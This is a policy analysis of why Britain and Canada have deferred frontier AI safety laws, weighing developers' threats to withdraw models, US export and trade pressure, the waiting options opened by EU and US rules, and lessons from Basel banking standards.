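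Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Breese reported that he was more dismissive at Labour's conference soon afterwards. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and its copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated English law, under which a developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil suit from the copyright owners. Narayan's argument also leaves out imported models, since British copyright law may discourage training in Britain but does little about models trained abroad and sold there.

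### Reynolds's argument and the committee's reply

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a different reason from Narayan's when he warned on 6 December 2026 that a law could make Britain lose access to frontier models. Constantin reports that he also rejected a legal duty of independent testing before release, the central part of the 2024 proposal, as counter-productive. He described the AI race as largely a competition between the United States and China, and said that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

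His two main claims are hard to reconcile. If a British law would not change how companies build models, complying with it should cost them little, and they would have little reason to leave. Both claims can be true only if the law would burden companies without reducing the risk, or if companies feared its influence on other countries more than its direct cost. By then, ministers had also attributed the missing bill to investment, copyright and a lack of need. Because the government gave changing reasons for the same decision, each reason deserves less weight as an explanation.

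MPs from three parties had made the opposite case on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Britain has not defined the harms and levels of risk it will accept. It has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally. Developers do not have to report incidents or produce safety evidence before release. Ministers lack the power to restrict or halt deployment, and safeguards are inadequate for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The other two gaps concern liability and redress, and protection for whistleblowers.

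Reynolds's objection applies to some of these gaps more than others. Britain could define acceptable risk, or protect whistleblowers in London offices, without giving developers a reason to leave the market. The fear that they would leave is at least plausible for compulsory access, evidence before release and a power to stop, because these would all affect when a company can launch a product.

The committee conceded that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". According to Constantin, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The two positions are consistent, because a law on sales can cover models trained abroad. Byrne's reply leaves open whether sellers would accept those terms.

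The committee also argued that people will adopt AI only if they trust it, and estimated that adoption could add up to £38 billion to output each year. That figure uses the top of an OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth, and the bottom would give about £12 billion. A supporter of Reynolds could use the same numbers, because they also suggest how much Britain might forgo if it lost access to the best models.

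### When a developer would leave

Suppose a developer makes a profit of π in Britain. A new duty would cost it *C* to comply with there, and accepting the duty would cost it a further *P* by setting a precedent that other countries follow. The developer leaves if

*C* + *P* > π.

Suppose a developer's profit from a country is 100, the cost of compliance is 20 and the cost of the precedent is 90. Staying costs 110, so the developer leaves. Without the precedent, staying would cost only 20, and the developer would still keep 20 of its profit if compliance became four times as expensive. With the precedent, halving the cost of compliance lowers the total to 100, where the developer is indifferent, while halving the cost of the precedent lowers it to 65. A government that responds to threats by trimming paperwork is therefore reducing the cost that matters less to the developer's decision.

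The precedent matters so much because its cost depends on the developer's markets in the rest of the world, while the profit it would lose by leaving comes from Britain alone. Suppose the same duty would cost the developer 900 if all its other markets adopted it, and that they are ten percentage points more likely to do so if it complies in Britain than if it leaves. The expected cost of the precedent is then 10% of 900, or 90. Leaving would punish Britain, but the developer would benefit mostly from discouraging other countries from adopting the duty.

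This gives a middle power a defensible reason to legislate after a larger jurisdiction. The EU's economy is roughly five times Britain's, and if profit grows in proportion, a developer facing the same precedent would lose 500 by leaving the EU, so it would stay. Once the EU has legislated, a British law that copies it sets little precedent, and *P* falls towards zero. But much of that EU law is already in place. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and the Act gives the European Commission powers to test a model itself and have it restricted or withdrawn. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that goes with these duties and kept selling in Europe. If Britain accepted the evidence companies already prepare for the Commission, *C* would be small as well. A duty to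 submit every frontier model to a state laboratory before release goes further than the EU's rules, so Britain would set a precedent by imposing one.

*P* can also be negative, because a developer may benefit from the precedent a law sets. Anthropic said in a June 2026 statement that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. A company that means this might welcome a well-drafted British law, especially one that bound its rivals. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that some people in the laboratories had said intervention was needed, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Such statements are weak evidence of what companies would do, because companies often support regulation in general but oppose each actual bill. They are still some reason to doubt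 that every developer's *P* is large.

Leaving altogether is also the most expensive form of withdrawal. A developer could withhold only its newest model and keep selling the older ones. If the newest model earned 30 of the 100 and the duty applied only to that model, costs of 20 for compliance and 15 for precedent would exceed its earnings and justify keeping it out of Britain, but would fall far short of justifying a full exit. Competition discourages withholding the model, because customers who want the best available one may move to a rival that complies and never come back.

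A developer's threat to withdraw its models can deter a government even if the developer would probably stay. Let *B* be the benefit of the law if the developer stays and *L* the country's loss if it leaves. Passing the law is worthwhile, on average, only if the chance that the developer leaves is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is four times the benefit, the limit is 20%. A minister who thinks there is a 25% chance of losing the models will then hold back, even though compliance is three times as likely, and the developer has good reason to encourage that belief. The loss is easy to overstate, though, because it is the difference between the withheld model and the best one still on sale, which may be a few months of progress.

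### What companies have done

Technology companies have withdrawn products over new laws and regulators' orders often enough to give some idea of how they behave.

| Company and place | What it withheld | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Australia, February 2021 | News on Facebook, over a law to make platforms pay publishers | It restored news after about a week, once the government had amended the bill |
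| Meta, Canada, since August 2023 | News on Facebook and Instagram, over a similar law | The block has lasted for years |
| OpenAI, Italy, March 2023 | ChatGPT, after an order from the privacy regulator | It returned after four weeks with new privacy notices and age checks |
| Google, EU, 2023 | Its Bard chatbot | It launched there nearly four months after Britain |
| Apple, EU, 2024 | AI features for the iPhone | It launched them about five months after the United States |
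| Meta, EU, since 2024 | A licence for EU companies to use its Llama models that handle images | It kept the exclusion for the next version in 2025 |

Meta's news block in Australia succeeded, though it also took down the pages of health departments and emergency services, which Meta called a mistake. Within days, the government agreed that the treasurer would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it. Meta then signed some deals, and the government never applied the law to it. Canada's government did not give in to Meta, which kept blocking news there. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year under the same law.

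Meta had little to lose by giving up news in Australia. By its own account, news made up less than 4% of what Australians saw in their feeds, and the company kept selling advertising next to everything else. In the terms of the calculation, π was small and the precedent was important, because many governments were thinking of copying Australia. A company that sells access to a frontier model would be withholding its main product if it withdrew. The closest parallel is Google, which told the Australian Senate in January 2021 that it might withdraw its search engine, then made deals with publishers and stayed.

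Canada's experience also shows that a company can withhold a product from a country and still invest there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* reports that Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, though it still withholds news in Canada over a law it opposes.

OpenAI's return to Italy is the most encouraging case for a legislator. The regulator asked for changes that were easy to make, and OpenAI made them even though other European regulators were watching. The regulator later fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI contested the fine but stayed in the country. But Italy applies EU privacy law, so a company that refused to comply there would have risked trouble in the other member states. Britain lost that protection when it left the EU.

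Most of the delays to European launches concerned privacy and competition law, and most ended within six months. Meta's licence for Llama comes closest to what Reynolds fears, because Meta used it to keep its newest models from companies across the bloc for more than one model generation. European consumers could still use products that contained those models.

Britain has its own precedent for losing access to foreign technology. In January 2025 the government ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted files that users store on its servers. According to Computing, Apple would have had to weaken the encryption for everyone in the world to comply. It instead withdrew the stronger protection from British users, but continued to sell them phones.

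These cases suggest that a complete exit is unlikely and a late or incomplete launch quite likely. However, none of them involves a duty to test models for safety. The table also leaves out any case in which a company's threat persuaded a government to drop a bill before the vote, because the company never had to withdraw anything. The record therefore probably understates how often such threats work.

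### Who cut off access to Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was the most abrupt loss of access so far, and it was unrelated to any middle power's laws. The order was an export control directive, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an American official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

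The US government's letter to Anthropic cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It nevertheless turned off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

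The British government's testers lost access in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official gave Politico the reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to AISI. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October *Telegraph* report that the administration had reversed the request.

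Britain had no AI safety law in June or September and still lost access, so deferring legislation doesn't guarantee supply. AISI had even helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, which is the kind of cooperation ministers recommend. The episode does support Reynolds's point that the danger of losing access is real. It also shows that the American government can cut off access regardless of how a developer weighs its British profits against its costs. Nobody knows whether a British law would provoke it to do so again.

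Constantin, citing *The Guardian*, reports that officials worry AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. The worry is sensible. Developers let AISI see unreleased models partly because it finds flaws for them and can't punish them. If its findings could lead to a fine or a ban, a company's lawyers would advise showing it as little as possible. Parliament could reduce the problem by separating testing from enforcement, or by barring a regulator from using what companies disclose voluntarily. But the committee's point that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access looks stronger after September, when a request from another government was enough to interrupt that access.

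A statutory right of access would not have solved the problem either. If American law forbids a company to share a model and British law requires it, the company will obey the government that can imprison its executives. Byrne's approach is more robust to this conflict because it makes testing a condition of sale. A developer that cannot submit a model for testing cannot sell it in Britain, but an American ban would already prevent that sale.

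Canada has drawn a different lesson from its dependence. David Lametti, its ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the country does not want to rely on the giant American cloud companies. Its strategy of June 2026 favours Canadian-controlled computing, coalitions on particular issues and laws against specific harms rather than a single AI act. The Council on Foreign Relations says the American trade war and the Mythos cut-off influenced this thinking. They can't have caused Canada's AI bill to fail, since it lapsed in January 2025, seventeen months before Anthropic turned Mythos off. Computers alone also don't replace a frontier model, and Canada's government has committed C$2 billion to computing, less than a sixth of what Meta is spending on its one site in Alberta.

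### American trade pressure

Washington can also retaliate against goods unrelated to AI. It retaliated against Canada over a digital services tax. The tax was 3% of large companies' Canadian revenue from online marketplaces, advertising, social media and user data, backdated to 2022. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

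Canada's retreat fully meets the standard of proof for coercion set by Simmons and colleagues, while the case of the British AI bill meets it only in part. The American administration clearly disliked AI regulation in general, but nobody has published a demand that Britain drop its bill or a tariff that depended on it. In February 2025, Labour's sources described a government anticipating a reaction, which may be just as effective as an explicit threat but is much harder to prove.

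Most of the documented American demands concern digital taxes and platform rules. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to digital services taxes, including Britain's, and to examine whether British and EU rules encouraged censorship. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or with special rules for online services and digital markets. Although the chip threat wasn't aimed at AI laws, it matters for AI because a country without advanced chips can't run frontier models on its own soil.

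The trade deals of 2025 follow the same pattern. The EU confirmed it would not charge large online services for using its telecoms networks. South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its platform rules or network fees, and Malaysia agreed not to impose a digital services tax on American companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act was about to take effect when Seoul and Washington published the terms of their deal in November, but the terms do not mention it. They were the obvious place for Washington to object if it regarded the law as a serious trade barrier.

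The United States has made a few demands about AI rules themselves, mainly concerning the EU and international bodies. In April 2025, two months after Vance's speech in Paris, the American mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to oppose its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission still published a final version in July. In September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

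| American demand | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, June 2025 | Digital services tax | Canada withdrew the tax within days |
| South Korea, November 2025 | Platform rules and network fees | South Korea promised not to discriminate |
| EU, April 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose AI | The Commission published the code |
| Britain, September 2026 | Early access for AISI's testers | Anthropic held back a model, and Washington relented in October |

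Britain kept its own digital services tax when it signed a trade deal with the United States in May 2025, which shows that a government can resist US pressure. That September the two countries signed a non-binding technology agreement that included a commitment to "pro-innovation" AI policy, and in December Washington suspended the agreement amid wider trade disputes. British ministers accepted some risk of retaliation for a tax that raises hundreds of millions of pounds a year. An AI safety law would raise no money, and the industry most likely to complain about it is the one ministers are trying to attract.

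Tariff threats have also become harder to carry out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers statute behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, although other trade laws still allow him to retaliate against foreign digital rules. American policy on AI safety has also softened since Britain first postponed its bill. The Straits Times interpreted the October reversal on AISI as a sign of this, members of Congress have proposed frontier laws of their own, and Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump when he spoke to MPs in November. If fear of the administration's hostility had been the main obstacle, the bill should have become easier to introduce during the autumn of 2026, but Reynolds rejected it in December.

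## Waiting to see which rules the larger jurisdictions adopt

A government can have a good reason to wait even if no company threatens to leave and no foreign government threatens tariffs. If the United States or the EU is about to settle its own rules, a country that legislates first may have to revise its law. Suppose Canada required an impact assessment for software that screens job applicants, and a year later the EU defined the risky cases differently and required different tests. Canada's Parliament would have to amend its law to remove the conflict, and its regulator would have to rewrite the guidance. A company that sells the software in both markets would have to pay for a second assessment. British regulators postponed their bank capital rules for a similar reason, to see what the United States would do.

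### The option value of waiting

The economic theory behind this argument began with nature conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to develop a natural area, for example by damming a river and flooding its valley. Flooding the valley can't be undone if it turns out to be worth more than expected, but waiting leaves the option to build later. They showed that this asymmetry lowers the value of building now, even for someone indifferent to risk, as long as waiting brings information.

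In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied the same reasoning to companies. In their example, a factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either 300 or 100, with equal chances. With interest at 10%, building now has an expected value of 600. Waiting a year is worth 773, or 173 more, because the company then builds only if the price has risen.

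A law resembles the factory in that nobody gets back the money spent on complying with a version that Parliament later replaces. Let *m* be the chance that a law passed now fails to match the later foreign standard, *R* the cost of rewriting it (including what companies pay the second time), and *h* the harm the law would prevent in a year. If the foreign decision is certain to arrive in a year, waiting pays only if

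*h* < *mR*.

If a law passed now has a 0.5 chance of not matching the larger jurisdictions' rules, and rewriting it would cost 10 units, the expected cost of rewriting is 5 units. Waiting a year is then better only if the law would have prevented less than 5 units of harm in that year.

Foreign decisions are often late, however. Suppose this one has only a 25% chance of arriving in any given year. The expected wait is then 1 ÷ 0.25, or four years, and the expected harm during the wait is 4*h*. Waiting is now better only if *h* is below 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The chance that the decision still hasn't come after four years is 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

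A minister may decide whether to wait one year at a time, rather than choosing the whole four-year wait at once. If the foreign decision always seems a year away, she compares one year's harm with the expected rewriting cost of 5 each time. With harm of 3 a year, she keeps waiting, and on average she accepts 12 of harm to avoid that cost.

The rewriting cost also depends partly on how the law is drafted. A short statute that leaves definitions and thresholds to regulations might cost 2 to bring into line instead of 10. The limit on tolerable harm then falls to 1 if the foreign decision comes on time, and to 0.25 if it is delayed as before. Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026) recommends a similar approach for Canada. The law firm worries that heavy rules would drive AI work to countries with lighter ones, but it suggests a "backstop" law that sets out principles and lets the government add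 restrictions as new harms appear.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Arrow and Fisher's argument favoured leaving the valley alone because developing it was the irreversible choice. That makes the argument hard to use against a safety law. Parliament can repeal a testing duty, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of computers, or bring back people killed with its help.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model. Publication would bring benefits of 12, but there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that would cause harm of 100. Publishing now has an expected value of 12 − (0.1 × 100) = 2. A year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 2. If the developer then publishes the model only if it is safe, the expected value is 0.9 × (12 − 2) = 9. Waiting is therefore worth 7 more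 than publishing now, but the government can require it only if a law already allows it to hold back a release. In this example, the option value of waiting to publish is a reason to pass the law early.

Even a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh the cost of rewriting a law. A law that removes a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of losing 5,000 prevents an expected loss of 5 a year, enough to meet the one-year threshold. If the foreign decision slips, removing a one-in-four-thousand chance is enough. Nobody can estimate probabilities this small with much confidence, which may be why ministers and their critics reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

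The reversal is weaker for a middle power than for the United States. A Canadian order wouldn't stop a company from publishing weights in California, and Canadians could still download them. The reversal applies best where a national law can prevent the harm itself, as with a release by a domestic developer or the use of an untested model to run the electricity grid. Laws can also do lasting damage, since a company that moves away may not come back.

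### Canada's bill

Canada initially went ahead without waiting for the EU to finish its AI Act. In June 2022, while the EU's Act was still a proposal, the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of C-27, a larger bill that also reformed privacy law. According to *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, the new regime was meant to "remain interoperable with international markets". David Lametti, who was justice minister when the bill appeared, told the Council on Foreign Relations that it was "edging more towards the European model". The Canadian and EU drafts were similar enough for two Canadian lawyers to compare them in August 2022, in Hearn and Young's *Comparison of key provisions in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2022).

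The EU and Canadian drafts both applied their main duties to risky uses, which the EU called "high-risk" and Canada called "high-impact". The EU listed these uses in annexes, while Canada left the criteria to later regulations. This would have made Canada's rules easier to rewrite, because ministers could have copied the EU's final list without going back to Parliament.

The same flexibility made the bill hard to defend. Businesses said it was too vague and would stifle innovation, while digital rights groups wanted stronger enforcement and more consultation, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Liberals won't reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues*. Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, found from public records that the government had consulted far more businesses and industry groups (216) than academic organisations (28) or civil society groups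 (nine), according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*.

ChatGPT appeared five months after the bill was introduced, and the bill had no provisions specific to general-purpose systems. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover them, while the EU's legislators were fixing the same omission in their own draft. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, prorogued Parliament and the bill lapsed.

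Mark Carney's government, which took office that spring, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In June he said he would concentrate on AI's economic benefits instead of "over-indexing" on regulation. BetaKit reports that he called the old bill "not gone", but he also said the government would not devise a Canadian solution and "go it alone". In October he promised "light, tight, right" rules and legislation on data privacy and deepfakes, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws*.

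Canada's national strategy of 4 June 2026, *AI for All*, contained no general AI law. The law firm Miller Thomson took this to mean that the government was not considering one for now, and told businesses waiting for a rulebook that the wait "just got longer". In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government instead promised "clear-eyed agility" as circumstances changed.

The government did introduce narrower measures. Bill C-34, which followed six days after the strategy, would give companies that offer chatbots a duty to act responsibly. One advocate thought its effectiveness would depend heavily on details still to be settled (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Solomon has also proposed a Canadian Digital Safety Commission to oversee privacy and social media, and promised that it could impose "billions of dollars in fines"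 (BetaKit, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). The proposed maximum is C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, so a company would need revenue of about C$33 billion to face a fine of even C$1 billion. These measures mainly concern how companies treat users and their data, and would not replace AIDA's general framework.

### Was Canada matching, or was the bill bad?

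The timing counts against the idea that Canada gave up its bill to wait for Europe. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, five months before the Canadian bill lapsed. A finished European text should have made the bill easier to complete, since its drafters could see the rules they were trying to match.

The dates fit a little better with the idea that Canada was waiting for the United States. Donald Trump had won the American election in November 2024, though he had not yet taken office when the bill lapsed. But no foreign decision is needed to explain why it lapsed. Trudeau prorogued Parliament because he was resigning, and prorogation ended every unfinished government bill. The bill's defects help to explain why it was still unfinished after two and a half years.

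AIDA's defects alone do not explain what happened afterwards as well. The privacy and online safety bills lapsed on the same day as AIDA, and the government has since proposed new measures on both subjects. It could have rewritten AIDA with clearer definitions, and in June 2025 Solomon was still considering which parts to revive. A lack of parliamentary time would have affected the other bills too.

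Solomon gave more than one reason for his caution. He said he feared that other states would "leapfrog ahead of us on a competitive advantage", which is a concern about competition for investment. His reluctance to regulate alone is closer to a wish to match larger jurisdictions. Hemmadi notes that the American administration had threatened to retaliate against countries that imposed new requirements on American technology companies. Solomon had already seen such pressure, and when Hemmadi asked him about copyright, he cited Canada's difficulties with its digital services tax and its law on payments for news.

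Canada may also have learned from Europe's troubles. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, considers it justifiable to drop an EU-style act because the framework has not taken hold worldwide and the EU has struggled to implement it. But in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, he finds the lack of clear transparency requirements harder to understand, and criticises the government for deferring the hard choices. Canada could require companies to disclose where they use AI, or what they trained a model on, without copying the EU's whole system of risk categories.

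On this evidence, Canada tried to match Europe while drafting its AI bill, which then failed because of its defects and a political crisis. Canada probably chose not to replace the bill more because of competition and American pressure than because it planned to copy a foreign law once it was ready.

### Which EU duties moved

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun to apply. The preamble explains that technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected".

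| Duty under the EU's AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
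| Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists the dates in the last column. The omnibus also changed the substance of the rules. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. AI in machinery largely moved to separate machinery rules. A country that had copied the 2024 text would already need to amend its law to match.

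The duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to AI safety legislation, stayed on schedule. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use its powers over these models since 2 August 2026 and can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

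The AI Office has begun to use these powers. It sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Canada's original bill focused on high-impact uses, and the EU has fallen behind its timetable for regulating those. The bill's late amendments concerned general-purpose systems, for which the EU has kept to its timetable. A government could therefore reasonably say in December 2026 that it is waiting for the EU to finish its rules on hiring software. That would be harder to say about frontier models, because the EU adopted its rules for those in 2024 and is now enforcing them.

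### Where American law stands

The United States still has no federal law on frontier safety. Osler describes American policy as a mixture of existing law, executive action and supervision by sector, with states adding laws on particular risks. California has a frontier law, and New York's governor signed another, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. That same month, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

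*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, while Representative Lori Trahan's sets no binding federal safety standards. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three would override stronger state laws. A foreign drafter who wanted to match US law would have to guess which proposal, if any, will pass.

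The morning after the November 2026 midterm elections, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected the Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, and thought this made strong federal AI legislation much more likely. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party cannot wait until the 2028 election to deliver it.

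Trump can still veto any bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. On Hashim's figures, the Democrats would need at least 11 more senators and 29 more representatives to do that if every member voted. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January. If Trump refuses to sign, a country waiting for a federal law could wait until 2029.

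Even a federal law might not settle which American rules to match. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. A middle power that wants to copy an American law can already copy California's, which binds many of the leading developers where they are based. This would risk some later mismatch, but less than writing a separate Canadian or British version would.

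### What a waiting country has learned

Governments that waited have learned from the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI. The EU set deadlines before the technical standards existed and then had to move them. Canada avoided that mistake by waiting, though it could also have passed its law and left the start date open.

The European experience has taught them much less about the danger that ministers in smaller countries mention most often, which is losing investment or access to models. In the first section's example of learning, the probability that a testing duty was harmful fell from 50% to 25% when developers stayed in the first country to adopt one. That assumed that a harmful duty would probably have driven them out. The EU is too large a market for most developers to abandon. Suppose there was a 95% chance that they would stay there even if the duty was harmful, and a 99% chance if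 it was harmless. When they stay, the probability that the duty is harmful falls only to

0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 49%.

A middle power can copy a larger jurisdiction's law but learn almost nothing from it about how developers would treat a smaller market. A law in a country of similar size would be a better test. South Korea has one, though developers face less pressure during its grace period on fines. If every other middle power waits for a larger jurisdiction, none of them will produce better evidence.

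## What banking rules show

Bank regulators have been deciding since 1988 whether to follow rules written elsewhere, so their record is much longer than that of AI law. These rules set how much capital, or shareholders' money, a bank must have. A bank that funds 100 of loans with 92 of deposits and 8 of capital can lose 8 before its depositors are at risk. Shareholders often prefer less capital because it raises their return in good years, but the public may have to pay if the bank fails. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agrees on minimum standards for bank capital. These standards have no legal force until a member writes them into its own rules, and the only pressure to do so comes from reviews by other members and concern for its reputation.

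The first standard, Basel I, required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks estimate some of the risks with their own models, and Basel III required more and better capital after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel I was 30 pages long, Basel II more than 300 and Basel III more than 600, according to *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017). Countries outside the Basel Committee have no duty to follow the standards, yet by 2005 about 120 countries reported applying Basel I.

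### Simmons's four cases

The best-known explanation of why some financial rules spread like this and others don't is Beth Simmons's *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001). It starts from the dominance of the United States in finance, with Britain as its closest partner. American regulators write rules for domestic reasons and won't withdraw them just because other countries refuse to follow. What happens next depends on whether regulators elsewhere gain by copying the new rule, and on how much it harms the dominant financial centre if they don't.

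| | Divergence harms the dominant centre a lot | Divergence harms it little |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Bank capital: markets spread the rule, and an international body gives technical help | Accounting for share offerings: markets spread the rule almost unaided |
| **Others gain by not copying** | Money laundering: the rule spreads only under political pressure | Sharing information on securities fraud: piecemeal harmonisation, through bilateral deals |

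Capital rules spread because outsiders, who can't easily tell whether a foreign bank is sound, judge it partly by the rules it must follow. A governor of Australia's central bank warned that once the leading countries had a standard, banks elsewhere risked looking like "somewhat inferior institutions" if their regulators did not adopt it. The United States also had reason to care about rules abroad, because a weak foreign bank could pass on its losses through loans between banks. American and British regulators agreed on a common approach. Japan, Germany and France then accepted it with minor changes, by some accounts because they feared that their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. In a 1994 survey of 129 countries, all had capital requirements, and 92% reportedly used a method like Basel's.

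A country can profit from holding out against money laundering rules, because the fewer places still offer secrecy, the better the terms they can get for it. As late as 1986 the United States was the only country where money laundering was a crime. Congress threatened to shut uncooperative foreign banks out of the American payments system, but this achieved little. In 1989 the rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force to review each other's laws and publicly criticise laggards. Turkey changed its law after several years as the only member that had not made laundering a crime. Simmons describes the overall convergence as hard fought and far from complete.

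Accounting rules spread without such pressure. American regulators required foreign companies to use American accounting rules if they wanted to sell shares in New York. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz did so, its 1993 profit of DM615 million became a loss of DM1.8 billion. Companies accepted the rules because they wanted American investors' money. Poor accounts in Frankfurt did the United States little harm, so it had no need to lobby the German government.

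In the fourth case, a regulator investigating fraud needs files held abroad. The foreign regulator gains nothing by handing them over and may face complaints from local firms. American regulators therefore negotiated agreements country by country, more than ninety of them by the end of 1997. Simmons concedes that this case fits her framework least well, because the framework predicted less cooperation than there was. After hidden trading losses destroyed the British bank Barings in 1995, regulators began to see secrecy about trading positions as a danger to the whole financial system. The next year, 49 exchanges and clearing houses signed a multilateral agreement.

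Simmons chose her four examples to illustrate four combinations, so their fit with the framework does little to test it. She also admits that the harm from another country's laxity is very hard to measure in advance. More useful here is her argument that a large, competitive centre is unlikely to abandon a rule it wants just because smaller rivals undercut it. This limits how far standards can fall, even if the smaller rivals race among themselves, but only if the large centre has a rule. For bank capital, Simmons thought a race to the bottom was conceivable as long as there was no obvious standard for others to adopt.

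### Which countries governments follow

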